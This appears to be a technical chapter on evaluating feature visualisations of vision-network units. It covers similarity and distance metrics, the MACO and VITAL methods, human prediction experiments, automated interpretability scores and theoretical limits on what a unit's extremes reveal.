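A score well above 1 may mean that an image is unusually typical of its category, so a higher score isn't necessarily better. Suppose each photograph's activations consist of a part common to its category and an unrelated part of its own, and that two photographs from the same category have a correlation of $\rho$. An image with only the common part would have a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with each photograph. If $\rho$ is 0.50, that is 0.71, and with a different-category baseline of 0.20 the score would be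 1.7.

Averaging over layers also hides differences between them. A strong penalty for departing from the starting photograph gave excellent similarity in early layers but worse similarity in later ones. With no penalty, the images became more like ordinary visualisations. An intermediate penalty gave the best average, but a plot of similarity at each layer would show where the match was good.

### Distances between sets of images

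Path similarity compares images in pairs. Other measures compare a whole set of visualisations with a set of photographs. The most common is the Fréchet distance, usually called FID when the activations come from an Inception network. It summarises each set by its average activations $\mu$ and its covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the activations vary and which ones vary together:

$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

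"Tr" means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single neuron, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

Sets with quite different activations can have a distance of zero. Suppose that half the photographs give a neuron an activation of 0 and the other half give it 2, while the visualisations' activations follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Both sets have the same average and standard deviation, so their distance is zero, although most visualisations have activations that no photograph has. If all categories are pooled, the distance also doesn't depend on which visualisation belongs to which unit, so swapping the cat visualisations with the doughnut ones would leave it unchanged.

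The optimal-transport distance takes the full shape of each distribution into account. It is the smallest average distance by which the activations in one set would have to move to become those in the other. For one neuron and two sets of $n$ images, the best solution is to sort both lists and pair them in order:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_{(i)} - z'_{(i)}\right|$$

where $z_{(i)}$ and $z'_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest activations in each set. In the example above, $W$ is about 0.54, so it detects the difference. For a whole layer, however, a reliable estimate requires a great many images, and even two random samples of photographs can appear far apart. An evaluator should measure that gap as a baseline. Calculating the distance separately for each channel is easier, but it can't distinguish images in which fur and whiskers appear together from images in which they appear separately.

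Both distances also depend on the network that supplies the activations. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) compared visualisation methods on several networks. For DenseNet121, their own method, also called VITAL, had a Fréchet distance of 0.27 in that network's activations, slightly worse than the 0.20 of an earlier method, DeepInversion. In ResNet50's activations, VITAL did better than DeepInversion, with 79 against 93. The paper's main text says that its distances use ResNet50's activations, but the figures in its main table match those that the supplement lists for each network's own activations, which makes them easy to misread.

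### Recognition by the target network and by a second model

A simpler test for category neurons measures how often the network assigns a visualisation to the intended category. Passing shows that the search reached its target, but the noise image that CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper would also pass. A very high activation has the same weakness. Bladon and Bent's optimised face image had a predicted response four times that of a photograph, but they say the model isn't necessarily treating it as a face in any everyday sense.

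DeepInversion, published in 2020, illustrates the problem. It raises the category score while matching the averages and variances of activations recorded during training, and it usually generates many images together. When Görgün and colleagues used it to make images for ResNet50, the network classified all of them correctly, whether they were made 64 at a time or one at a time. CLIP recognised 29.9% of the images made in batches of 64, but only 4.7% of those made individually.

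If a second model recognises an image, the image is less likely to merely exploit a quirk of the target network. CLIP, for example, can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each category and choosing the closest. But recognition by the second model doesn't show that the unit responds to what was recognised, because the second model would also recognise a picture that a generator had made from the category name alone. It might also fail to recognise an accurate picture of a texture with no name, or of a quirk specific to the target network, and such a quirk could be the most important thing for an evaluator to find.

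Some programs rate an image's quality without a reference image, and their scores contain no information about the unit being visualised. Zhou and colleagues used two of them, QualiCLIP and NRQM, on visualisations of 100 features. Of the older methods, MACO scored higher than DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP (0.42 to 0.33) but lower on NRQM (4.5 to 6.7). EnergyDPS scored highest on both, but led by only 0.04 on NRQM.

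### The metrics and human study for MACO

Fel and colleagues proposed three metrics along with MACO, their method for constraining an image's frequencies. The plausibility score is the distance between a visualisation's activations in the network's intermediate layers and those of the nearest photographs of its category. The other two are the Fréchet distance and a transferability score, which measures how often six other classifiers recognise the intended category. They calculated all three from 500 visualisations per network, each for a different category. The table compares MACO with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* and shows the average of the six classifiers' results.

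| Measure (MACO / Fourier) | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility distance, lower is better | 1,473 / 1,815 | 1,097 / 1,817 | 1,248 / 1,837 |
| Fréchet distance, lower is better | 231 / 250 | 242 / 258 | 313 / 318 |
| Recognised by other classifiers | 81% / 40% | 64% / 40% | 91% / 38% |

MACO did better on every measure, but by very different amounts. On ResNetV2, its average recognition rate was more than twice as high, while its Fréchet distance was less than 2% lower. The Fréchet distance for 500 real photographs would be a useful baseline, because a sample that small will give a distance above zero even for real images.

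An ablation on FlexiViT suggests that the frequency constraint wasn't the main reason for MACO's better Fréchet distance. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops, noise and transparency map, its distance was 325, compared with 313 for the Fourier method without its own random transformations. MACO kept a small advantage in plausibility, at 707 compared with 736. Evaluators need to test part of a method separately in this way before crediting it with an improvement.

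Fel and colleagues excluded methods with learned generators from the comparison because a generator trained on photographs would improve the plausibility and Fréchet scores. They acknowledge that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations.

They therefore also ran a human study. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who performed significantly below chance. Each of the remaining 174 saw MACO images with the transparency map, MACO images without it, Fourier images, or no visualisations. In each of 57 trials, the participant saw two copies of a photograph with a square covering a different part of each, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. The trials covered 19 categories in each of three networks.

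The placement of the squares made a large difference. In one copy, the square covered the part whose removal reduced the activation most. In a pilot with 42 people, the square in the other copy went wherever it kept the activation highest, which was often on the background. Pilot participants who had seen no visualisations were right 83% of the time. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved this square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

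In the main study, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.0 times as high with MACO and its transparency map as with no visualisation, and 2.5 times as high with MACO alone. (Doubling the odds would raise a 60% success rate to 75%, for example.) Both MACO groups also did significantly better than the Fourier group, which did not differ significantly from the group with no visualisations. The two MACO groups did not differ significantly from each other.

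This is good evidence that MACO's images contain usable information about these neurons. But every neuron represented a named category, so a participant who recognised a peacock in the visualisation could choose the copy that showed more of the peacock. No group saw real photographs as explanations, so the study can't show whether MACO was more helpful than natural references. ViT was harder to predict than the other two networks, and the statistical model assumed that each kind of visualisation helped equally in all three, so the study gives little information about whether MACO is especially useful for newer networks.

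### VITAL

VITAL makes an image whose activations are distributed similarly to those of a set of real reference photographs, rather than one that maximises an activation. For a category neuron, the references are 50 random training photographs of that category. For a hidden neuron, they are the 50 small patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

The method compares one channel at a time. It sorts the channel's activations across all positions, does the same for each reference, and averages the references' sorted lists. The error for that channel is

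$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(z_{(i)}-\bar z'_{(i)}\right)^2$$

where $P$ is the number of positions, $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest activation for the synthetic image, and $\bar z'_{(i)}$ is the average for the references. This is a squared version of the transport distance. The search adjusts the pixels to reduce the error across channels and several layers, with small penalties for roughness and large pixel values.

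For example, suppose a channel has four positions and its sorted reference activations are 0, 0, 1 and 7. An image with an activation of 7 at every position has an error of (49 + 49 + 36 + 0) / 4, or 33.5. The error therefore discourages the repeated patterns that activation maximisation often produces. An image with the same four activations in different places has no error, so the channel's error doesn't constrain the layout. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL struggles with complex spatial arrangements and some of the animals it generates have an unrealistic structure.

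A hidden neuron's reference images may also contain things that are irrelevant to it. If a neuron detects beaks and most of the birds are standing on grass, matching all the activations would reproduce the grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance before sorting. It calculates relevance by working backwards and dividing the neuron's activation among earlier neurons according to how much each contributed. Channels for grass then have little influence, even if they are highly active.

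The table shows the results for ResNet50's category neurons. The real photographs are limited to correctly classified ones.

| Images | Correct by ResNet50 | Correct by CLIP | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

CLIP recognised VITAL's images almost as often as real photographs. For one vision transformer, ViT-L-16, it recognised VITAL's images more often (68.2% versus 64.8%), perhaps because VITAL's images are unusually typical of their categories.

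The results for the older methods may be too low. ResNet50 itself recognised only 29.4% of MACO's images, whereas Fel and colleagues found that six other classifiers recognised 82–97% of the MACO images they had made for ResNetV2. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the networks and some settings differ. Görgün and colleagues also compared synthetic images with the top 50 photographs for each of 90 hidden neurons. A randomly chosen synthetic image activated the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph 56% of the time for VITAL, but only 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. The last two methods are designed to maximise activation, so one would expect them to do much better than the photographs, and it's possible that the settings didn't suit them.

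The scores also did not reflect an improvement the researchers could see. They found MACO's images easier to read at a resolution of 1,024 pixels than at 224, yet ResNet50's accuracy on them fell from 29.4% to 2.1%.

### VITAL's user studies

Görgün and colleagues ran a three-part study with 58 people. In the first part, participants saw a category name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's picture reflected it. In the second, they rated how well pictures of hidden neurons matched photographs that strongly activated those neurons. In the third, they described a picture in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the true category name.

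In the first two parts, VITAL received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher than theirs. Its lowest-scoring images also did better, with a 5th-percentile score of nearly 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

The third part is the most informative, because participants had no name or photograph to guide them. In the second part, they compared the visualisations with photographs of the kind that VITAL uses as references, which gave VITAL an advantage over MACO. None of the three parts tested whether participants could predict how a neuron would respond to a new image.

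A second study, with 42 people, did test prediction, using a task like MACO's. For category neurons, participants answered correctly 100% of the time with VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier method. For hidden neurons, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. The study covered only four category neurons and nine hidden ones. The category percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method, in which case participants got only three more right with VITAL than with MACO. Görgün and colleagues don't report a group without visualisations, and people in MACO's pilot were right 83% of the time without any, so it is hard to tell how much the pictures helped.

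### Circular evaluation

A method that matches the statistics of natural images will do well on measures of those statistics. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge this when they call the Fréchet distance "aligned with our objective". DeepInversion has a similar advantage on that measure. It also has an advantage on ResNet50's accuracy because it optimises the category score directly.

ResNet50's accuracy on VITAL's images is a less independent test of the method than it appears. ResNet50 averages each channel in its last convolutional layer over all positions, then scores each category with a weighted sum of those averages. VITAL matches the sorted activations in that layer, and therefore their averages too. If the match were perfect, the image would have exactly the average category scores of its 50 reference photographs, so the network would almost certainly classify it correctly. Görgün and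 colleagues also mapped the activations just before ResNet50's output, and VITAL's images for five dog breeds lay in the centre of the clusters formed by real photographs. The same reasoning applies to this result, because VITAL was designed to place its images there.

A more serious concern is that VITAL's standard version for categories, which doesn't use relevance, doesn't involve the category neuron. It uses photographs chosen by category label and matches only hidden layers. Even if the output weights of the cat and doughnut neurons were swapped, VITAL would still draw a cat from the cat photographs. The image can show how the hidden layers represent cats, but not how the cat neuron uses that information.

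Görgün and colleagues also tried relevance weighting on category neurons. In the image for agaric, a type of mushroom, only the cap and the colour of its spores remained. They describe the choice as a trade-off between images that people understand and images faithful to the network's reasoning. The scores in the table come from the version meant to be easier to understand.

Experiments with different references show which measures can detect a problem. These experiments replaced the training photographs with test photographs, varied the number of references, and mixed images from other categories into the references.

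| References for VITAL | Correct by ResNet50 | Correct by CLIP | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 training photographs | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| 5 training photographs | 99.5% | 57.6% | 40 |
| Test photographs | 99.3% | 61.6% | 66 |
| With 20 images from other categories | 99.9% | 47.3% | 113 |

Contamination had no effect on ResNet50's accuracy, but it greatly reduced recognition by CLIP. Using only five references improved the Fréchet distance but made the images harder for CLIP to recognise, so an evaluator who relied on the distance alone would have chosen the less recognisable images. The distance may have improved because averaging fewer photographs makes the images more varied, which brings their covariance closer to that of real photographs.

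The experiment with test photographs shows that VITAL doesn't depend on the network's training images, but a held-out evaluation would also need separate photographs for the comparison. It helps to hold out some layers as well. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last of ResNet50's five blocks was enough to produce good images. An evaluator could match those two blocks and then run the path similarity check on the three in between. Görgün and colleagues don't report this check. For feature accentuation, the check should likewise exclude the layer used in the penalty.

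Even a held-out comparison mainly measures how natural an image is. A randomly chosen photograph of a cat would do well on almost every measure in this section, although it reveals very little about what the cat neuron responds to. At least one measure should therefore depend on the unit's behaviour. For example, the evaluator could use the visualisation to predict which details of new photographs affect the unit's activation, then edit those details and record the change.

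## Testing whether people can predict activations from the images

People study visualisations to learn what will activate a unit, so an evaluator can test the images by asking people to predict activations from them. Borowski and colleagues ran such an experiment, and several later human studies of individual units have used its design.

### The forced-choice task

In each trial, a participant sees reference images for one unit and two new photographs, called queries. One query produces a very high activation in the unit and the other a very low one. The participant picks the query that better matches the strongly activating references. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. If participants choose correctly more often with one kind of reference than with another, that kind gave them more usable information.

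Borowski and colleagues usually showed nine images with high activations on one side of the screen, nine with low activations on the other, and the two queries in between. In the synthetic condition, they made both sets with the method from *Feature Visualization*, minimising the activation for the low-activation set. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 3, had no time limit, and learned the correct answer after every trial. They didn't need to know anything about neural networks, and the researchers described the strongly activating photographs to lay people as the "favorite images" of a computer program.

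The researchers deliberately made the task easy. Out of 50,000 photographs, the weak query came from the 20 with the lowest activations, and the strong query came from those ranked 91st to 110th highest. The results therefore estimate the upper limit of how much the references could help.

### Natural references helped more

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels of InceptionV1. The researchers had chosen 36 of the channels at random and the other nine because their visualisations looked clear. Participants were right 92 ± 2% of the time with natural references, 82 ± 4% with synthetic ones, and close to chance without references. (The margins here and below are two standard errors.) On correct trials, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references than with synthetic ones, and they chose the highest confidence rating more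 often.

A second experiment tested 13 lay people and 10 experts on 80 channels and varied the number of references. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) also repeated the basic comparison online with 260 people, split evenly between the two kinds of reference.

| Experiment | References shown | Synthetic | Natural |
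|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | 9 high, 9 low | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, 23 people | 9 high, 9 low | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, 23 people | 1 high | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online, 260 people | 9 high, 9 low | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

In their abstract, Borowski and colleagues give 65% for the single synthetic image. Natural references were ahead every time, by 9 to 19 points. Accuracy with nine synthetic images varied much more between experiments than accuracy with nine natural ones, so the 82% is not a fixed property of the method.

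Experts and lay people did about equally well ($p = 0.44$). The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but this result supports recruiting participants online. The hand-picked channels were only slightly easier than the random ones, and in most layers participants did better with natural references than with feature visualisations.

Some channels differed from the average. For one channel, four of the ten participants in the first experiment were right with synthetic references, while nine were right with natural ones. For another channel, it was the other way round. Ten answers per channel are too few to measure either difference well, but an evaluator who has both kinds of image may do best to look at both.

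An obvious objection is that the natural condition asks people to match photographs with photographs. Someone who sees nine dogs can choose the query with a dog in it without knowing what about dogs activates the unit. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to help people understand how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reason to use photographs as queries, but it doesn't show that the participants had identified the cause of the activation.

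### Covering part of a photograph

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that synthetic images are better than photographs at showing what causes a unit to activate. If they are right, a person who has seen a unit's visualisation should be able to predict how the unit's activation changes when something covers part of a photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on 18 channels of InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers.

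In their task, which Fel and colleagues later adapted for MACO, people choose between two partly covered copies of a photograph. Here the photographs activated the channel very strongly, and a square 40% as wide as the image covered part of each copy. After trying every position, the researchers put one square where it left the activation lowest and the other where it left the activation highest. If both copies show the same dog, for example, participants have to know whether the channel responds to the head or the legs, not just that it responds to dogs.

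The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five groups. Four groups saw nine references each:

- synthetic images
- natural images with high activations
- five natural images and four synthetic ones
- natural images, blurred except for the patch that mattered most to the channel

The fifth group, which saw no references, was still right 60 ± 3% of the time. The group with synthetic images was right 67 ± 4% of the time (68% in the paper's abstract), and the other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. All four kinds of reference were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

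Simple rules did nearly as well. Choosing the copy with more of the main object visible scored 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area. The score for the object rule may be too low, because it relied on three of the researchers to identify the main object in each photograph and on random guesses whenever they were unsure. Combining their judgements by majority vote raised the score to 70%, higher than that of any online group.

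These results do not support the claim that synthetic images show causes better. They are weaker evidence that the two kinds of image are equally good, because the margins of error allow a difference of about five points in either direction. The task also seems to leave little room for improvement, since two of the researchers who designed it scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Part of the difficulty is that the two squares had similar effects in some photographs, and people tended to do better when the effects differed more. But Fel and colleagues found an advantage for MACO with their version of the task, so it can detect differences between methods.

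Natural images no longer had an advantage in this experiment. Some of their advantage in the forced-choice task probably came from matching whole scenes, which doesn't help when both queries show the same scene. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so this explanation isn't certain.

### Nine networks

Both experiments used a single network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the forced-choice task on nine networks, from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They drew 84 units at random from each network and collected about 30 answers per unit. Altogether, 76,000 answers passed their quality checks.

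To test the synthetic images fairly, the researchers adjusted the search for each unit, because the usual settings suit GoogLeNet and can fail badly on other networks. They made the images as varied as possible while ensuring that each one activated the unit at least as strongly as the top photograph did. They left the two vision transformers out of the synthetic condition because they didn't trust the available method for making the images.

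With natural references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks, and few of the differences between networks were significant. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't improve accuracy. Natural references were more helpful than synthetic ones in all seven networks where the researchers tested both, so the result of Borowski and colleagues extends beyond InceptionV1. The closest thing to an exception was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations to an image designed to fool a network. Its synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but still much less helpful than photographs.

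People were also poor at telling when they had misread a synthetic image. Confident answers were more often correct than hesitant ones for almost every network when the references were natural, but for two networks at most when they were synthetic. An evaluator therefore can't replace the prediction test by asking people how clear the images seem.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for people judging units in ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP. They kept the references but replaced the extreme queries with photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's range. The mildest change took the strong query from the 99th percentile of activations, where about 13,000 photographs in ImageNet's training set still activate the unit more. Accuracy with natural references fell sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic references and less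 extreme queries, people did little better than chance on ResNet-50. Units that people found easy with extreme queries were not reliably easy with less extreme ones.

A score of 80% in the standard task therefore means that people can tell the images that activate a unit most from those that activate it least, but not that they could predict the unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

A unit may respond to different things at different activation levels, so it may be unfair to test people on moderate activations after showing them only extreme ones. Zimmermann and colleagues examined the distribution of activations for a sample of units and found a single smooth peak in each, with no separate cluster at the top. This is some reassurance, but the content can change gradually along a smooth distribution. In the work on EnergyDPS, for example, one feature responded to tennis balls at high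 activations and to green surfaces at lower ones. If people fail on moderate queries, an evaluator can give another group moderately activating references. If that group does well, the extreme references were incomplete. If it also does badly, the unit may be hard to describe.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing a few hundred units on people cost about $12,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task. Their program uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Let $q^+$ be the strong query, $q^-$ the weak one, $E^+$ the references with high activations and $E^-$ those with low ones. If $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity between a query and a set of references, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

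$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ converts any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly that probability moves away from 50%. Suppose that the strong query has a similarity of 0.50 to the high references and 0.30 to the low ones, while the weak query has 0.35 and 0.40. The bracket is then 0.25, and with $\alpha = 6$ the probability is 82%. The score for a unit, called the machine interpretability score, is the average over 20 such trials.

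The program's scores closely matched the results of the nine-network study, with average scores across networks and conditions having a correlation of 0.98 with human accuracy. For individual units the correlation was 0.80. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because each human score is based on some 30 answers. They also chose the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then tested them on 236 people. As predicted, people found the high-scoring units easier than random units and the low-scoring units harder.

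With this tool, they could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores.

The program predicts accuracy well in this particular task, mainly with natural references. The researchers warn that other kinds of explanation may need different settings, so anyone who wants to use it to rank visualisation methods should first check it against people's answers for those methods. The program also can't show whether a person has found the cause of an activation, because it never runs the network on an edited image and compares only the pictures' overall visual similarity.

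A program that uses no information about causes can predict how well people do, which suggests that people could also be relying on general resemblance.

### Answering by elimination

Two of the four terms in the formula concern the references with low activations. A participant can use these in the same way. If the low references show corn and one query shows corn, the other query must be the right answer, even if the high references make no sense. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants reported doing this. It was one reason for the second experiment, which included layouts without low references.

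Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people can do by elimination. They took trials from the nine-network study and replaced the high references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th of 50,000. These photographs carry almost no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 46 people scored 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

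The baseline therefore differs between networks, which affects how they compare. ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the original study (83% against 80%), but ViT-B/32 was further above its own baseline (about 26 points against 23).

The reversal depends on subtracting the baseline, however, and a different correction removes it. Suppose that a participant either understands the unit and answers correctly, or doesn't understand it and falls back on elimination. If $A$ is the observed accuracy and $b$ the baseline, the share of trials with real understanding is

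$$k = \frac{A - b}{1 - b}$$

This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The safest conclusion is that the forced-choice scores can't rank these two networks. The same caution applies to the automated scores for the 835 networks, because elimination raises those scores too. The automated scores are easier to fix, since running the program again with mid-ranking photographs as $E^+$ would estimate each network's baseline.

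Colin and colleagues apply their criticism to comparisons between networks, but it could also apply to a comparison between synthetic and natural references in one network. Both conditions use the same network and queries with the same activation levels, but their low references differ. A weak query is a photograph, which may be easier to match with other photographs than with synthetic images. If so, elimination would help more in the natural condition. Colin and colleagues ran their control only with natural references, so the size of this effect is unknown.

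For a rough estimate, suppose that elimination gives 60% accuracy with natural references, as it did for ResNet-50, and only 50% with synthetic ones. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, both kinds of reference would then be 32 points above their baselines, so natural references would lose their lead. With the formula for $k$, they would still lead by 80% to 64%. In the online replication, natural references would stay ahead under either correction.

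The trials with a single high reference are better evidence because they had no low references to use for elimination. Natural images still led in those trials, by 73% to 64%. Elimination may have widened the gap in the larger layouts, but it can't account for all of it. The occlusion task also shows no low references, but its baseline is a problem because people can score 60% by looking for the main object.

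### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks in which the participant cannot answer by ruling out a second photograph. In the first, the participant sees an explanation of a feature and clicks where the feature should be active in a new photograph. They call success in this task localizability. In the second, the participant describes the feature in a short sentence, and they call success semanticity.

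The researchers compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised, meaning they were trained on category labels. The other four were foundation models, trained on broad data for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text. The units were sparse autoencoder features from each network's final representation. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers chose the three features that mattered most to each network's prediction, which gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network. They analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

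To score a click, they made a heatmap of the new photograph by covering random parts of it and recording how the feature's activation changed. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap with lower values than the clicked point, and $p_\mu$ the share with values below the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

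If 70% of the heatmap is below average and the participant clicks on a point hotter than 85% of the heatmap, the score is 0.75. A click on a point with exactly the average value scores 0.5, whether the feature covers a small spot or half the picture.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would score less than that on a concentrated heatmap. In the example, 70% of random clicks would land in the cooler area and score 0.25 on average, and the other 30% would average 0.75, so the overall average would be 0.40. People also don't click at random. They tend to look at the main object, and the features that matter to a network's prediction are probably often on it. A group that clicks without seeing any explanation would give a more realistic baseline.

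The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and small crops of the photographs that most activate the feature. Descriptions matched with the wrong feature have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table also shows participants' confidence in their descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 5.

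| Network | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on localizability and both measures of semanticity. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them. Accuracy on standard vision benchmarks didn't predict any of these scores. Networks whose features were active in small, confined areas did better. The rank correlation between this property and localizability was 0.91, but six networks are too few to show that one causes the other.

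The scores depend partly on the tools used to compute them. When the researchers made the heatmaps with another method and rescored the same clicks, ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell from second to fourth. The plausibility measure relies on CLIP, one of the networks under test, although the results held up reasonably well when the researchers used six other models instead.

In every trial, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of those photographs. The study therefore can't rank synthetic images against natural ones. An evaluator could adapt the tasks for that purpose by giving one group only the synthetic image and another only the photographs. The evaluator should leave the heatmaps out of the main comparison, or add them for a separate group, because they show people where to look and synthetic images have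 no equivalent in this design.

### A checklist for prediction experiments

- Include a group that sees no references. In the occlusion experiment, comparing the other groups with 50% instead of with this group would have exaggerated how much the images helped.

- Include uninformative references as well, separately for each kind of image. For photographs, replace the high references with mid-ranking ones and keep the low references. For synthetic images, use visualisations of unrelated units. A group without references can't reveal elimination, because it has no low references to work with. If the budget doesn't allow this control, leave the low references out of the whole experiment.

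- Choose units at random. Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer first and then a unit within it, because later layers tend to have more units and would otherwise dominate. To estimate an average for a whole network, it is usually better to test more units than to ask more questions about each. To judge individual units, plan for many answers: even with 30, the standard error of a unit's score can be 9 points.

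- Test middling activations as well as extreme ones. Draw some queries from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, report accuracy separately for each level, and record how far apart the two activations in each pair are.

- Keep the queries out of everything that went into the explanation. In the nine-network study, the 180 photographs with the highest activations served as references and the next 20 as queries. Check for near duplicates between the two sets.

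- Fix the rules for excluding participants before collecting data. The nine-network study rejected about 57,000 of its 133,000 answers, so a rule chosen afterwards could easily change the result. Useful checks include a few trials with an obvious answer and a minimum time for reading the instructions.

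## Deciding what a passed or failed test shows

If people predict a unit's responses correctly after seeing its visualisation, the result applies to the photographs and units in that experiment. An evaluator usually also wants to know whether the visualisation is a good guide to other photographs, or whether the method works for other units. Geirhos and colleagues proved that a visualisation alone can't guarantee this for most kinds of function, including neural networks.

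### What a function's extremes reveal

The theory treats a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image of $d$ values, each between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. It assumes a perfect visualisation method, one that finds the images with the lowest and highest possible activations and reports both activations:

$$\Phi_{\min\max}(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max})$$

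Someone who understands the unit should be able to use these four items to predict $f(x)$ for other images. A decoder is any rule for making this prediction, whether a person or a program applies it. The theory measures the error of the decoder's prediction $\hat f$ on the image where that error is largest, written $\lVert f - \hat f \rVert_\infty$.

Proposition 1 sets the standard to beat. A decoder that ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range:

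$$\lVert f - \hat f \rVert_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

According to Theorem 1, no decoder can promise to do better. For every decoder and every unit $f$, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind with exactly the same visualisation, for which

$$\lVert f' - \hat f \rVert_\infty \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Theorem 2 asks less of the decoder, which only has to say whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Let $m$ be the midpoint, and let $\mathbf{1}_{f>m}$ equal 1 for images with activations above it and 0 for the rest. Unless $f$ is constant, there is again an $f'$ with the same visualisation and

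$$\lVert \mathbf{1}_{f'>m} - \mathbf{1}_{\hat f>m} \rVert_\infty \ge 1$$

In other words, the decoder puts at least one image on the wrong side of the midpoint. (The paper prints a different norm in this formula, but its proof uses this one.)

The proof needs only one input variable. Suppose one function stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises steadily to 1 at $x = 1$, while another rises steadily from 0 to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. But at $x = 0.5$ the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The two outputs are also on opposite sides of 0.5 for every $x$ between 0.25 and 0.75, so the problem affects a range of inputs.

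The table shows which assumptions about the unit would guarantee good predictions.

| What the user knows about the unit | Can the extremes predict its activation? | Can they tell which half of the range it is in? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
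| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate $L$ | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
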